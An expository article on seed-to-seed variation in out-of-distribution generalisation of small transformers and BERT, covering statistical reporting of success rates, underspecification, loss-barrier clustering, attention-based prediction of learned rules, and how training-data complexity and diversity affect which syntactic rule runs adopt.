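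Once each run counts as a success or a failure, the share of successes is an estimate of the chance that a new seed will succeed. The familiar 95% interval for a proportion works badly with few runs. For 8 successes in 10 it extends from 55% to an impossible 105%, and for 10 in 10 it has no width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

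$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 8 successes in 10 runs, this gives an interval of 49% to 94%, so the data are consistent with either a method that works half the time or one that almost always works. Ten successes in 10 runs give 72% to 100%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs when the observed success rate stays at 80%.

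| Successful runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

Five seeds, the number used in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, can be enough to show that an outcome is possible, but are too few to estimate precisely how often it occurs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) uses the Wilson interval for grok-rates in a tiny arithmetic transformer, and treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between groups of ten seeds as noise. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. A study needs about 80 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%.

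*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) gives a rule of thumb of at least 30 seeds for someone who wants to pick one good network. Picking the best of 30 seeds is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't be used to estimate how a typical seed will behave.

### Comparing conditions seed by seed

Studies can compare conditions more precisely with the same number of runs by using the same seeds in every condition, as Qin and colleagues do with their 50 seeds. If a seed's starting weights make success more likely under both conditions, comparing that seed's results between the two removes this influence.

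McNemar's test is the standard method for such pairs when the outcome is success or failure. It ignores seeds that succeed under both conditions or fail under both, because they say nothing about which is better. Suppose $b$ seeds succeed only under condition A and $c$ only under condition B. If the conditions have the same success rate, each of these $b+c$ seeds is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. Unless $b$ and $c$ are equal, in which case the p-value is 1, the exact two-sided p-value is

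$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

In an example with 50 seeds, each run under both A and B, 30 succeed under A and 38 under B. If 28 succeed under both, then 2 succeed only under A and 10 only under B. If A and B were equally likely to succeed, those 12 seeds would split like fair coin tosses, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be 0.039, which is fairly convincing evidence of a difference. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 0.09, which leaves the difference doubtful.

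The gain from pairing depends on what the two runs in a pair have in common. Ootani's pairs share their data split, batch order and starting weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so pairing can't remove the effect of starting weights from a comparison of depths. Even identical starting weights may not help much if training magnifies tiny differences. The number of seeds whose outcome differs between the two runs gives a rough idea of how much pairing helps. In the example, 12 seeds changed outcome, compared with about 22 expected if the pairs had nothing in common.

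McNemar's test also can't show that a change had no effect on individual runs. When Ootani altered only the number of processor threads, 49 of 300 seeds changed outcome, but with 21 going one way and 28 the other, the test detected no significant difference in the overall rate ($p = 0.39$). Ootani therefore also reports the number of seeds that changed and a confidence interval for the difference in rates, which shows how large a shift the experiment could have missed.

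### What a study should report

Each seed's full OOD curve is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. In the text, one sentence can give the success rate, its uncertainty and the size of both clusters, such as "Of 50 runs, 31 ended above 95% (62%, Wilson interval 48% to 74%), 6 ended below 5% and 13 ended in between." TV belongs next to it, with the run length, the checkpoint spacing and the number of test sentences.

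Researchers should define success before they look at the results, and say whether the definition applies to the final checkpoint or the best one. Ootani counts a run as grokking if its best accuracy on unseen examples reaches 70%, and repeats the analysis at 60% and 80%. In one condition, the grok-rate falls from 90% to 70% when the threshold rises from 70% to 80%. The overall pattern holds, but an individual grok-rate can depend heavily on the threshold.

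Ootani also recommends reporting the processor type and thread count, and treating any dramatic effect in a single run as a hypothesis to test on more seeds. Ootani's early single-seed results had suggested that running on a graphics processor suppresses grokking, but the effect disappeared in a comparison of 100 paired seeds.

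## Why can models with the same in-distribution accuracy follow different rules?

The training questions fit both the linear rule and the hierarchical rule, so they don't determine which one a run will follow. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on ID test data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and you can't tell from ID accuracy which one the procedure has returned.

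Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that misleads every network in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so a network trained with another seed would probably have had the same fault.

Their simplest example of underspecification is a model of an epidemic, with no neural network in it. The number of infected people, $I$, changes at the rate

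$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and $S$ of the $N$ people in the population can still catch it. At the start nearly everyone can, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data can determine this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second.

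D'Amour and colleagues fitted the two numbers to early data by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The result depended on the starting value of $D$, much as a trained network may depend on its starting weights. The peaks of some forecasts differed by orders of magnitude.

Image classifiers show a milder version of this. In one experiment, 50 networks differed only in their seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of the same images. The networks that did slightly better on the standard test were not reliably better on the pixelated one.

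When training data fit more than one rule, models can learn different rules, but they don't always do so. Petty and Frank's training data also fitted both rules, and nearly all of their transformers followed the linear one. The architecture, the settings and the length of training can favour one rule so strongly that the seed hardly matters.

### Variation without deliberately ambiguous data

In the grammar experiments, researchers deliberately remove the deciding examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) asked whether seeds also differ without this deliberate removal. They took BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times, meaning that they continued its training on a labelled task. The task, from the standard dataset MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started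 from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples.

On in-distribution examples, all runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, contains pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. A network that relies on shared words will wrongly conclude that the second sentence does follow. The table gives the scores for five types of pair, where guessing would give 50%.

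| First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
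| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All the runs failed on the passive sentences in the last row, but scores on the other four types varied widely with the seed. Averaged over the five types, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, so no run came close to using grammar throughout. Runs split more sharply on question formation, where some end near 0% and others near 100%.

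D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT models they had pre-trained from different seeds, and found that the pre-training seed also affects these scores.

### Starting weights and data order

One seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so comparing seeds can't separate their effects. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) used a separate seed for each and ran every combination. It fine-tuned the large version of BERT on four tasks, with 25 initialisations and 25 data orders on three of them and 15 of each on the fourth, for 2,100 runs in total. The initialisation seed set only the starting weights of the added final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's weights.

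On one task, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.061 over all runs. The standard deviation averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initialisation and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two factors matter about equally. Fixing the initialisation removes only about a tenth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and fixing the data order removes even less, so most of the variation on this task depends on the particular combination of initialisation and data order.

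They also report that some seeds are better than others, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose the best and worst seeds to compare after seeing the results. Seeds picked this way will differ by chance alone. With 25 equally good seeds, the comparison would typically give a p-value of around 0.005, and only three of their eight p-values are far below that.

All these scores are for ID examples, and part of the spread comes from runs that failed to learn the task. Sampling noise is not the main cause, at least for the larger BERT model. Jordan fine-tuned that model 1,000 times on the same task and measured a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points, which he estimated would still be 2.08 with an unlimited test set. For the smaller BERT model, the measured value was 0.80 and the estimate was 0.21. But Dodge and colleagues' experiment can't show whether starting weights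 or data order decide between two rules that both fit the data, because that requires an OOD test.

### Barriers between solutions

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many separate low points, all about equally attractive, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs of this separation in the same 100 networks.

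Their method mixes the weights of two trained networks, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in different proportions. The mixture $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$ is itself a network, and as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 it moves in a straight line from one original network to the other. The height of the barrier between them is the largest amount by which the loss $L$ on this line exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two original losses:

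$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3.

Juneja and colleagues took the five networks that did best on the shared-word pairs and the five that did worst. Lines between two networks from the same group stayed at low loss, but lines from one group to the other crossed a barrier. They measured this loss on ordinary ID examples, on which all the networks do about equally well. (Curved low-loss paths may still join the two groups, because the measure only covers straight lines.)

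They then sorted all 100 networks into two clusters using only barriers in the ID loss. Networks in the larger cluster tended to be sensitive to how words group into phrases, while those in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. A network's cluster predicted its score on the shared-word pairs much better than sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises around the network's solution. A second task, detecting duplicate questions, gave similar clusters.

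The split by HANS score and the split by connectivity do not match perfectly. Networks near the boundary between clusters behave in an intermediate way, and ID accuracy also differs somewhat between the clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore slightly overstates the match when it calls the two splits essentially equivalent.

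Juneja and colleagues also followed the networks during fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task. Those well inside a cluster moved closer to its centre, and only some near the boundary crossed it. This fits the idea that separate basins trap runs. But separate basins can't fully explain the question-formation results, because some of those runs keep swinging between high and low OOD accuracy.

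The method may also be hard to apply to networks trained from scratch. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers that found barriers between such networks even when they shared their starting weights. If the same is true of small transformers, a barrier between two networks trained on question formation would not show that they follow different rules.

### A population of bracket classifiers

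A small artificial task makes it cheap to train many networks from scratch and vary one factor at a time. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, a workshop paper, presented 270 small transformers trained in this way and released their weights. The fuller study of the same networks is Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

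Each network reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and labels it true or false. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| Example | Equal counts | Properly nested | Where such strings appear |
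|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | Yes | Training and ID test, labelled true |
| `())))(` | No | No | Training and ID test, labelled false |
| `())(` | Yes | No | OOD test only |

The training data contain equal numbers of the first two kinds. The nesting rule labels all 1,000 OOD strings false, so OOD accuracy is the share that a network labels false. A network scores 0% if it follows the counting rule and 100% if it follows the nesting rule.

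Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They ran each of the 18 combinations 15 times, pairing five seeds for the starting weights with three for the order of the examples. Each run went through 200,000 strings five times. All 270 networks reached at least 99% ID accuracy.

Li and colleagues mapped the networks, placing those with similar answers to the OOD strings close together. The map shows one cluster for the counting rule and one for the nesting rule. An unexpected third cluster contains 18 networks that labelled an OOD string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one.

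### A shortcut that appears only on the OOD test

The networks that go by the first symbol score about 55% on the OOD test, which could easily pass for guessing. Counting the possible strings confirms the figure. Among all strings with $m$ opening and $m$ closing brackets, half begin with a closing bracket, and a share of $1/(m+1)$ is properly nested and so excluded from the OOD test. The share of OOD strings that begin with a closing bracket, which these networks correctly label false, is

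$$\frac{1/2}{1-\frac{1}{m+1}}=\frac{m+1}{2m}.$$

For strings of 20 brackets, close to the average length in the test, this is exactly 55%. But the score alone doesn't identify the shortcut, because some two- and three-layer networks also scored 55% at some point during training, and their individual answers didn't depend on the first symbol.

A network that classified ID strings by their first symbol alone would be only about 75% accurate, because half of the false strings begin with an opening bracket. Networks with 99% ID accuracy must therefore be doing something else on these strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol shortcut is left over from early training, and that the network later learns to override it on ID strings but not on OOD ones.

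Two observations support them. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that the training task no longer needs. Many of the one-layer networks that ended with the counting rule also seem to have gone through a stage at about 55%, and their answers at the saved checkpoints followed the first symbol.

A simpler possible explanation is that the network applies the same rule everywhere, answering "true if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one". This rule gives the right answer on every ID string, because the ID strings with equal counts are all properly nested and so begin with an opening bracket. On the OOD test, where the counts are always equal, its answer depends only on the first bracket. It would then be a third rule that fits the training data, one that nobody had planned. Weight decay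 could favour the counting rule over it because the counting rule doesn't need to check the first bracket. The published results fit both explanations, which may describe the same network in different words.

### Depth, weight decay and chance

Depth strongly affected which rule the networks learned. The table shows how many of the 90 networks at each depth ended in each group.

| Layers | Exactly 0% on the OOD test | At least 90% | Go by the first symbol |
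|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks tended to follow it more than three-layer networks did, which resembles the inverted-U relationship with depth that Murty and colleagues found. The number of attention heads made no detectable difference.

Weight decay made the runs more alike, but which rule it favoured depended on the network's depth. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned the counting rule, compared with 12 of the 30 without it. Weight decay also moved three-layer networks towards the counting rule, but moved two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. Weight decay therefore does not always favour the hierarchical rule, and the same rule may not be the simpler one for every network.

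Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following is categorical rather than a matter of degree, but their results support this only for the one-layer networks. Of the 180 deeper networks, 28 scored at least 90%, about 20 scored below 10%, and around 130 fell in between. Only three networks labelled every OOD string false. t-SNE, the method they used to map the networks, can make groups look more separate than they are. Some of the intermediate networks may also have needed more training, since training stopped after a million strings and some runs took up to 900,000 to reach stable ID accuracy.

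Li and colleagues also made the OOD comparison missing from Dodge and colleagues' experiment. With the settings fixed, they measured the range of OOD accuracy across three initialisations with the same data order, then across different data orders with the same initialisation. The ranges were similar in both cases. Many were at least 10 percentage points wide, and the widest were over 90 points. Changing either the initialisation or the data order can therefore be enough to change the rule a network follows, with hardly any effect on its ID accuracy.

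### Predicting the rule from attention

Two networks that give the same answers on in-distribution strings may compute those answers differently. Li and colleagues tested whether a network's attention patterns on these strings predict which rule it will follow on out-of-distribution strings.

A network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they looked at how strongly each head attends from that marker to each position in the string. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$. Position $j$ is a violation if $o(j)<c(j)$. In `())(`, for example, the third position is a violation because one opening and two closing brackets have appeared by then. A single violation shows that the string is not properly nested.

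A head tracks violations in a string if a single cut-off separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. In symbols, with $a(j)$ for the attention to position $j$, there is a threshold $t>0$ such that

$$a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)<c(j),$$

or the same with $o(j)\ge c(j)$ on the right, if the head prefers the other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. The counting rule needs only the totals at the end of the string, so a network that follows it has no need for such a head.

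None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with at least one such head on ID strings scored above 50% on the OOD test. About a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

Depth and weight decay also predict which rule a network follows, so attention is useful only if it improves predictions based on them. Li and colleagues tested this on networks left out when fitting the predictors. They report the probability that a predictor ranks a random network from the nesting cluster above a random network from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5.

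| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics on ID strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone best predict which rule a network will follow if other networks with the same settings have already been tested. Attention is a better predictor when the settings are new. General attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, are defined without reference to violations, yet they predict at least as well as the hierarchical heads. This suggests that the differences in attention between the two groups of networks extend beyond those heads.

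### The same method on question formation

When runs differ only in their seed, we can't use their settings to predict which rule each will follow. Li and colleagues examined this case in 79 six-layer networks trained on question formation using Qin and colleagues' procedure. They looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability that a network gives to the main auxiliary as the first word.

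The ranking measure was 0.76, so given one hierarchical and one linear run, the method identifies the hierarchical one about three times in four. The published precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that 45 of the 59 networks with such a head scored above 50% on the OOD test, as did 8 of the 20 without one. Predicting the rule from the head would be right for 57 of the 79 networks, compared with 53 for always guessing "hierarchical", so the head carries some information but is not reliable enough to predict the rule for a single network.

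It is also unclear whether these heads use the syntax tree, even though they correlate with OOD behaviour. In every ID sentence the main auxiliary is the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test.

### Heads that work against the rule

A head that predicts whether a network follows the nesting rule may not help carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this on the bracket networks by ablation (disabling part of a trained network and measuring what changes). They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check brackets with uniform attention, so the ablation doesn't in itself rule out the nesting rule.

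The effect of the ablation depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always pay more attention to violations. In networks with these heads, OOD accuracy fell after the ablation, as expected if the heads help to find violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to non-violating positions. In networks with these heads, OOD accuracy rose, so their attention had been suppressing the nesting rule. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, which makes it unlikely that other heads were responsible.

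The definition of the second type suggests why. An OOD string has equal counts, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore directs attention to positions that look fine and away from evidence that the string is badly nested. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on OOD strings. They don't think the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

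This finding applies only to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on OOD strings, whereas a real prediction can only use ID strings. About a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ID strings switch to favouring violations on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their ID behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. In question formation, disabling the predictive heads changed the average OOD score by less than one percentage point, so those heads neither carried out nor suppressed the rule in that task.

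The ablation lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Testing only on ID strings would have made the attention patterns seem unimportant, although they mattered a good deal on OOD strings.

### Doing without an OOD test

These results show that a network's internals can contain information about its OOD behaviour that ID accuracy does not. Juneja and colleagues' clusters also suggest this, and the barriers that define them can be calculated from the training data. But both studies used OOD scores from many networks to establish which internal features go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues also knew the two competing rules in advance and could look for heads that fitted one of them. Even so, the first-symbol shortcut became apparent only from the OOD answers.

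It is much harder to tell which rule a network follows when you have only that network and no list of possible rules. Li and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use on larger models, where each head matters less and the possible rules are unknown. D'Amour and colleagues recommend directly testing any important behaviour that ID accuracy doesn't guarantee. For question formation, such a test needs only sentences with a centre embedding, which are much easier to produce than a population of trained networks.

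## Which properties of the training data decide whether a run settles?

In the bracket experiments, changing a network's depth or weight decay changed which rule most runs learned. Qin and colleagues kept such settings fixed within each grammar task and varied the training data instead. They used the same 50 seeds for each main condition.

They varied the data's complexity, meaning the share of sentences with a centre embedding, and its diversity, meaning the number of different syntax trees among the sentences. They argue that complexity determines which rule a run learns, and diversity determines whether it learns a general rule at all. At intermediate levels of either property, many runs keep swinging between high and low OOD accuracy.

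### Centre embedding and the choice of rule

In the question-formation data, Qin and colleagues changed only the statements that the network has to copy. One version had no copied statements, another kept only the right-branching ones, and a third kept only those with a centre embedding. Every network reached 100% ID accuracy. No run scored above 75% on the OOD test when trained without copied statements or with only right-branching ones. Networks trained with only centre-embedded copies strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

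So the copied statements influenced a rule they never demonstrate. The three versions also differ in size, because removing copied statements leaves fewer training examples. But size can't explain the later question-formation results, since those datasets all have 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements.

Qin and colleagues explain the effect in terms of next-word prediction. In a right-branching sentence such as "my walrus does move the dogs", the auxiliary comes straight after its subject, so a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, can learn that *walrus* goes with *does* and *walruses* with *do*.

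In "the newts who do see my yak do fly", the second *do* agrees with *newts*, six words earlier, although the nearest noun, *yak*, would take *does*. A model based on word sequences would need sequences of seven words to connect the two. A vocabulary of 72 words gives 72², or 5,184, possible pairs, but 72⁷, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of seven. The grammar rules out most of these, but far too many remain to learn one by one. The clause in the middle also varies in length, so no single sequence length works for every sentence. A network that treats "the newts who do see my yak" as one unit can use the same agreement pattern each time, and it then already has the grouping that the hierarchical question rule needs.

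This differs from an explanation by Ahuja and colleagues, who used a Bayesian analysis to argue that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. Qin and colleagues object that this explains neither why networks learn the rule late nor why some seeds fail to learn it. They argue that the training sentences determine which rule is simpler for the network. But this doesn't fully explain why some seeds fail either. All seeds in a condition train on the same sentences, so chance must also play a part.

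### Tense inflection

For tense inflection, which needs no copying task, Qin and colleagues varied the proportions of the two sentence types directly, from about 5% to 95%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They tested each network on two kinds of OOD sentence. Right-branching sentences have a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Centre-embedded sentences have a relative clause there, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table".

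The networks favoured the hierarchical rule on the centre-embedded test whatever the training mix. They favoured it on the right-branching test only after training on a large share of centre-embedded sentences, and accuracy there was low when right-branching sentences dominated. A network trained mostly on right-branching sentences can therefore use the nearest noun after a prepositional phrase but the true subject after a relative clause. Saying that a network follows one rule is a simplification in this task, and a single OOD score can't describe such a network.

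The explanation based on word sequences is also less convincing here. In every training sentence, including the centre-embedded ones, the nouns that could compete for the verb are all singular or all plural. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" therefore never makes a mistake in training, so centre embeddings can't favour the hierarchical rule by exposing the simpler rule's errors. They might instead favour it by making the network keep track of unfinished clauses. After "the keys that unlock the cabinets", for example, the network has to predict that a main verb is still to come, which may lead it to represent the sentence as a tree.

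Another experiment, with 30 seeds per condition, compared two types of centre embedding. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", both verbs have *keys* as their subject. In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", the subject of *uses* is *bear*, and this subject-verb pair is nested between *keys* and *are*. If networks learned the hierarchical rule because they had to keep nested pairs apart, the second type should be more useful.

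The results for tense inflection suggest the opposite. Qin and colleagues trained networks on data with 99% centre-embedded sentences and varied the proportions of the two types within that 99%. Accuracy on both types and on right-branching sentences rose with the share of sentences like the first, but networks trained mainly on sentences like the second still clearly favoured the hierarchical rule. In question formation, the networks consistently favoured the hierarchical rule whatever the balance between the two types. So centre embedding matters in both tasks, but it's less clear which feature of it leads networks to favour the hierarchical rule.

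### The horseshoe plot

Qin and colleagues next tested whether runs settle when the data contain both kinds of sentence. They built five question-formation datasets with the same questions but different shares of right-branching sentences among the copied statements, ranging from 0% to 99%. To generate enough statements, they filled the syntax trees of the original sentences with new words, keeping the original distribution of trees.

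More runs were stable when one type of copied statement dominated, at 0% or 99% right-branching, than when the types were mixed. A run's total variation (TV) was low when its final OOD accuracy was near 0% or 100%, and high when it was in between.

In all five datasets, the stable runs ended at 0% or 100% accuracy. The mix of training data affected how many runs settled and which rule they settled on. With 10% right-branching copies, the stable runs formed two clusters, one for each rule, even though they had all trained on the same data. Tense inflection gave a similar horseshoe-shaped pattern, with accuracy measured on the right-branching test sentences.

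Qin and colleagues conclude that training stabilises only if a network commits to a rule. The plot is consistent with this claim but can't show which causes which, because TV and final accuracy both describe the same curve. Committing to a rule might make a run stable, or whatever makes a run unstable might prevent it from committing to a rule. The lack of stable runs with intermediate final accuracy is more informative, because the definition of TV would allow such runs. The effect of the data mix on the number of unstable runs is stronger evidence still, because the researchers set the mix.

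### The effect of one per cent

Near both ends of the range, changing the copied statements by one percentage point had a large effect. The table shows the results, with the right-branching share of all training statements added. That share never falls below half, because none of the 50,000 questions comes from a centre-embedded statement.

| Right-branching share of copied statements | Right-branching share of all statements | OOD result |
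|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 1% | 50.5% | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 10% | 55% | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| 99% | 99.5% | Consistently 0%, the linear rule |
| 100% | 100% | Close to 25%, neither rule |

Surprisingly, the drop between the first two rows comes from only 500 right-branching copies, in data that already contain 50,000 right-branching statements in the question half. The network has to predict the words of those statements too, so the total amount of right-branching text is very unlikely to explain the drop.

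Adding 500 right-branching copies breaks a perfect match between sentence type and task. Without them, every centre-embedded statement is to be copied and every right-branching one is to be turned into a question, so the network could predict the task from the statement alone, before reaching the marker that names it. Whether breaking this match affects which rule the network learns is an open question.

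Part of the drop may also come from Qin and colleagues' use of median accuracy to summarise the runs. Suppose 60% of runs end at 100% accuracy and the rest at 0%. If the share ending at 100% falls to 45%, the median falls from 100% to 0%, although only 15% of runs have changed outcome. The direction of the effect is still informative, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how many runs changed.

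The change between the last two rows is harder to attribute to the use of the median, because runs with 99% right-branching copies consistently score 0%. When the last 500 centre-embedded statements were removed, the networks stopped following the linear rule on the OOD test, and their accuracy rose to about the level of guessing among the four auxiliaries. Although a large share of centre-embedded copies favours the hierarchical rule, a very small share helps networks apply the linear one.

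Qin and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Right-branching statements are too much alike, they argue, because the main auxiliary always follows the subject noun. A prepositional phrase can come between them, as in "my walrus by the yaks does read", but it never contains an auxiliary. Training only on such statements gives a network no examples of an auxiliary inside a subject, so the network doesn't need a rule for handling one.

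A simpler explanation is that the network may fail because the test sentences are unfamiliar. McCoy and colleagues included copying to avoid this problem. To distinguish lack of variety from lack of exposure, an experiment has to keep the number of centre-embedded sentences constant and vary only how much they differ from one another.

### Counting and comparing syntax trees

Qin and colleagues measure diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees in the data. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share no words but have the same tree, so adding the second sentence to a dataset that already contains the first does not increase its diversity.

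They measure how far apart two trees are with tree-edit distance (TED), the smallest number of edits that turns one tree into the other. Each edit inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Differences in vocabulary don't count, so the two sentences above have a distance of 0.

In a simple grammar, for example, the distance between the trees for "my unicorn" and "my unicorn by the yak" is 5. The first tree has a noun phrase at the top, with a determiner and a noun below it. Turning it into the second tree means inserting a prepositional phrase, a preposition, a second noun phrase, and that phrase's determiner and noun. Qin and colleagues calculate the distance with the Zhang–Shasha algorithm, a standard method that finds the smallest set of edits without trying every possible set.

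For each OOD test sentence $S$, they then find the closest structure in the training data:

$$d(S)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{TED}(T_S,T).$$

Here $T_S$ is the tree of the test sentence $S$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of trees in the training data. If $d(S)=0$, the training data contains a sentence with the same structure, though perhaps with other words. If $d(S)$ is large, no tree in the training data closely resembles $T_S$.

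### Three levels of diversity

In the main diversity experiment, every dataset had 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded copies, a combination that favours the hierarchical rule. Only the number of distinct trees among the copies varied, so fewer trees meant more sentences per tree. If the copies were spread evenly, five trees would have 10,000 sentences each and 50 trees would have 1,000 each.

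The table shows the results for 50 seeds on each dataset. Its boundaries are approximate.

| Distinct trees among the copies | Course of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Relatively stable | Hierarchical rule on familiar structures only |
| About 5 to 20 | Often unstable | Few runs commit to a rule |
| About 50 or more | Most stable | Runs commit to the hierarchical rule |

Instability is thus highest at intermediate diversity, even though all the copied statements favour the same rule. This means that instability can't come only from mixing two kinds of sentence that favour different rules.

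The first row is also an exception to the horseshoe. These runs are steady, but they end at intermediate accuracies and follow neither rule consistently. The overall score doesn't explain why. Qin and colleagues grouped the test sentences by tree-edit distance from the nearest training tree and found that these networks scored at chance level only on structures unlike those in their training data. If a fifth of the test sentences had familiar structures, such a network might score 100% on those and 25% on the rest, for a total of 40%. A steady score of 40% would therefore not mean that the network was equally uncertain about every sentence.

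With somewhat more diversity, accuracy no longer depended on how far a test structure was from the training structures. Networks that had begun to extend the hierarchical rule beyond familiar trees could apply it to structures unlike any in their training data.

Qin and colleagues call the low-diversity outcome memorisation, but the networks memorise sentence structures rather than individual sentences. The familiar structures appeared in training only as statements to copy, never as questions, so the networks can't have stored the correct questions for them. Instead, they use something learned from copying a structure to form questions with it, but they don't learn to do the same with a new structure.

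### The same experiment with the linear rule

A second experiment tested whether commitment to the linear rule also needs diversity. Each dataset again had 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements, but 99% of the copies were right-branching. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct trees among the remaining 500.

Training was again least stable at intermediate diversity, and runs again settled on a rule only when the data were diverse, but this time the rule was usually the linear one. Varied centre-embedded sentences therefore made networks more consistent in following a rule that gives the wrong answer on centre-embedded questions.

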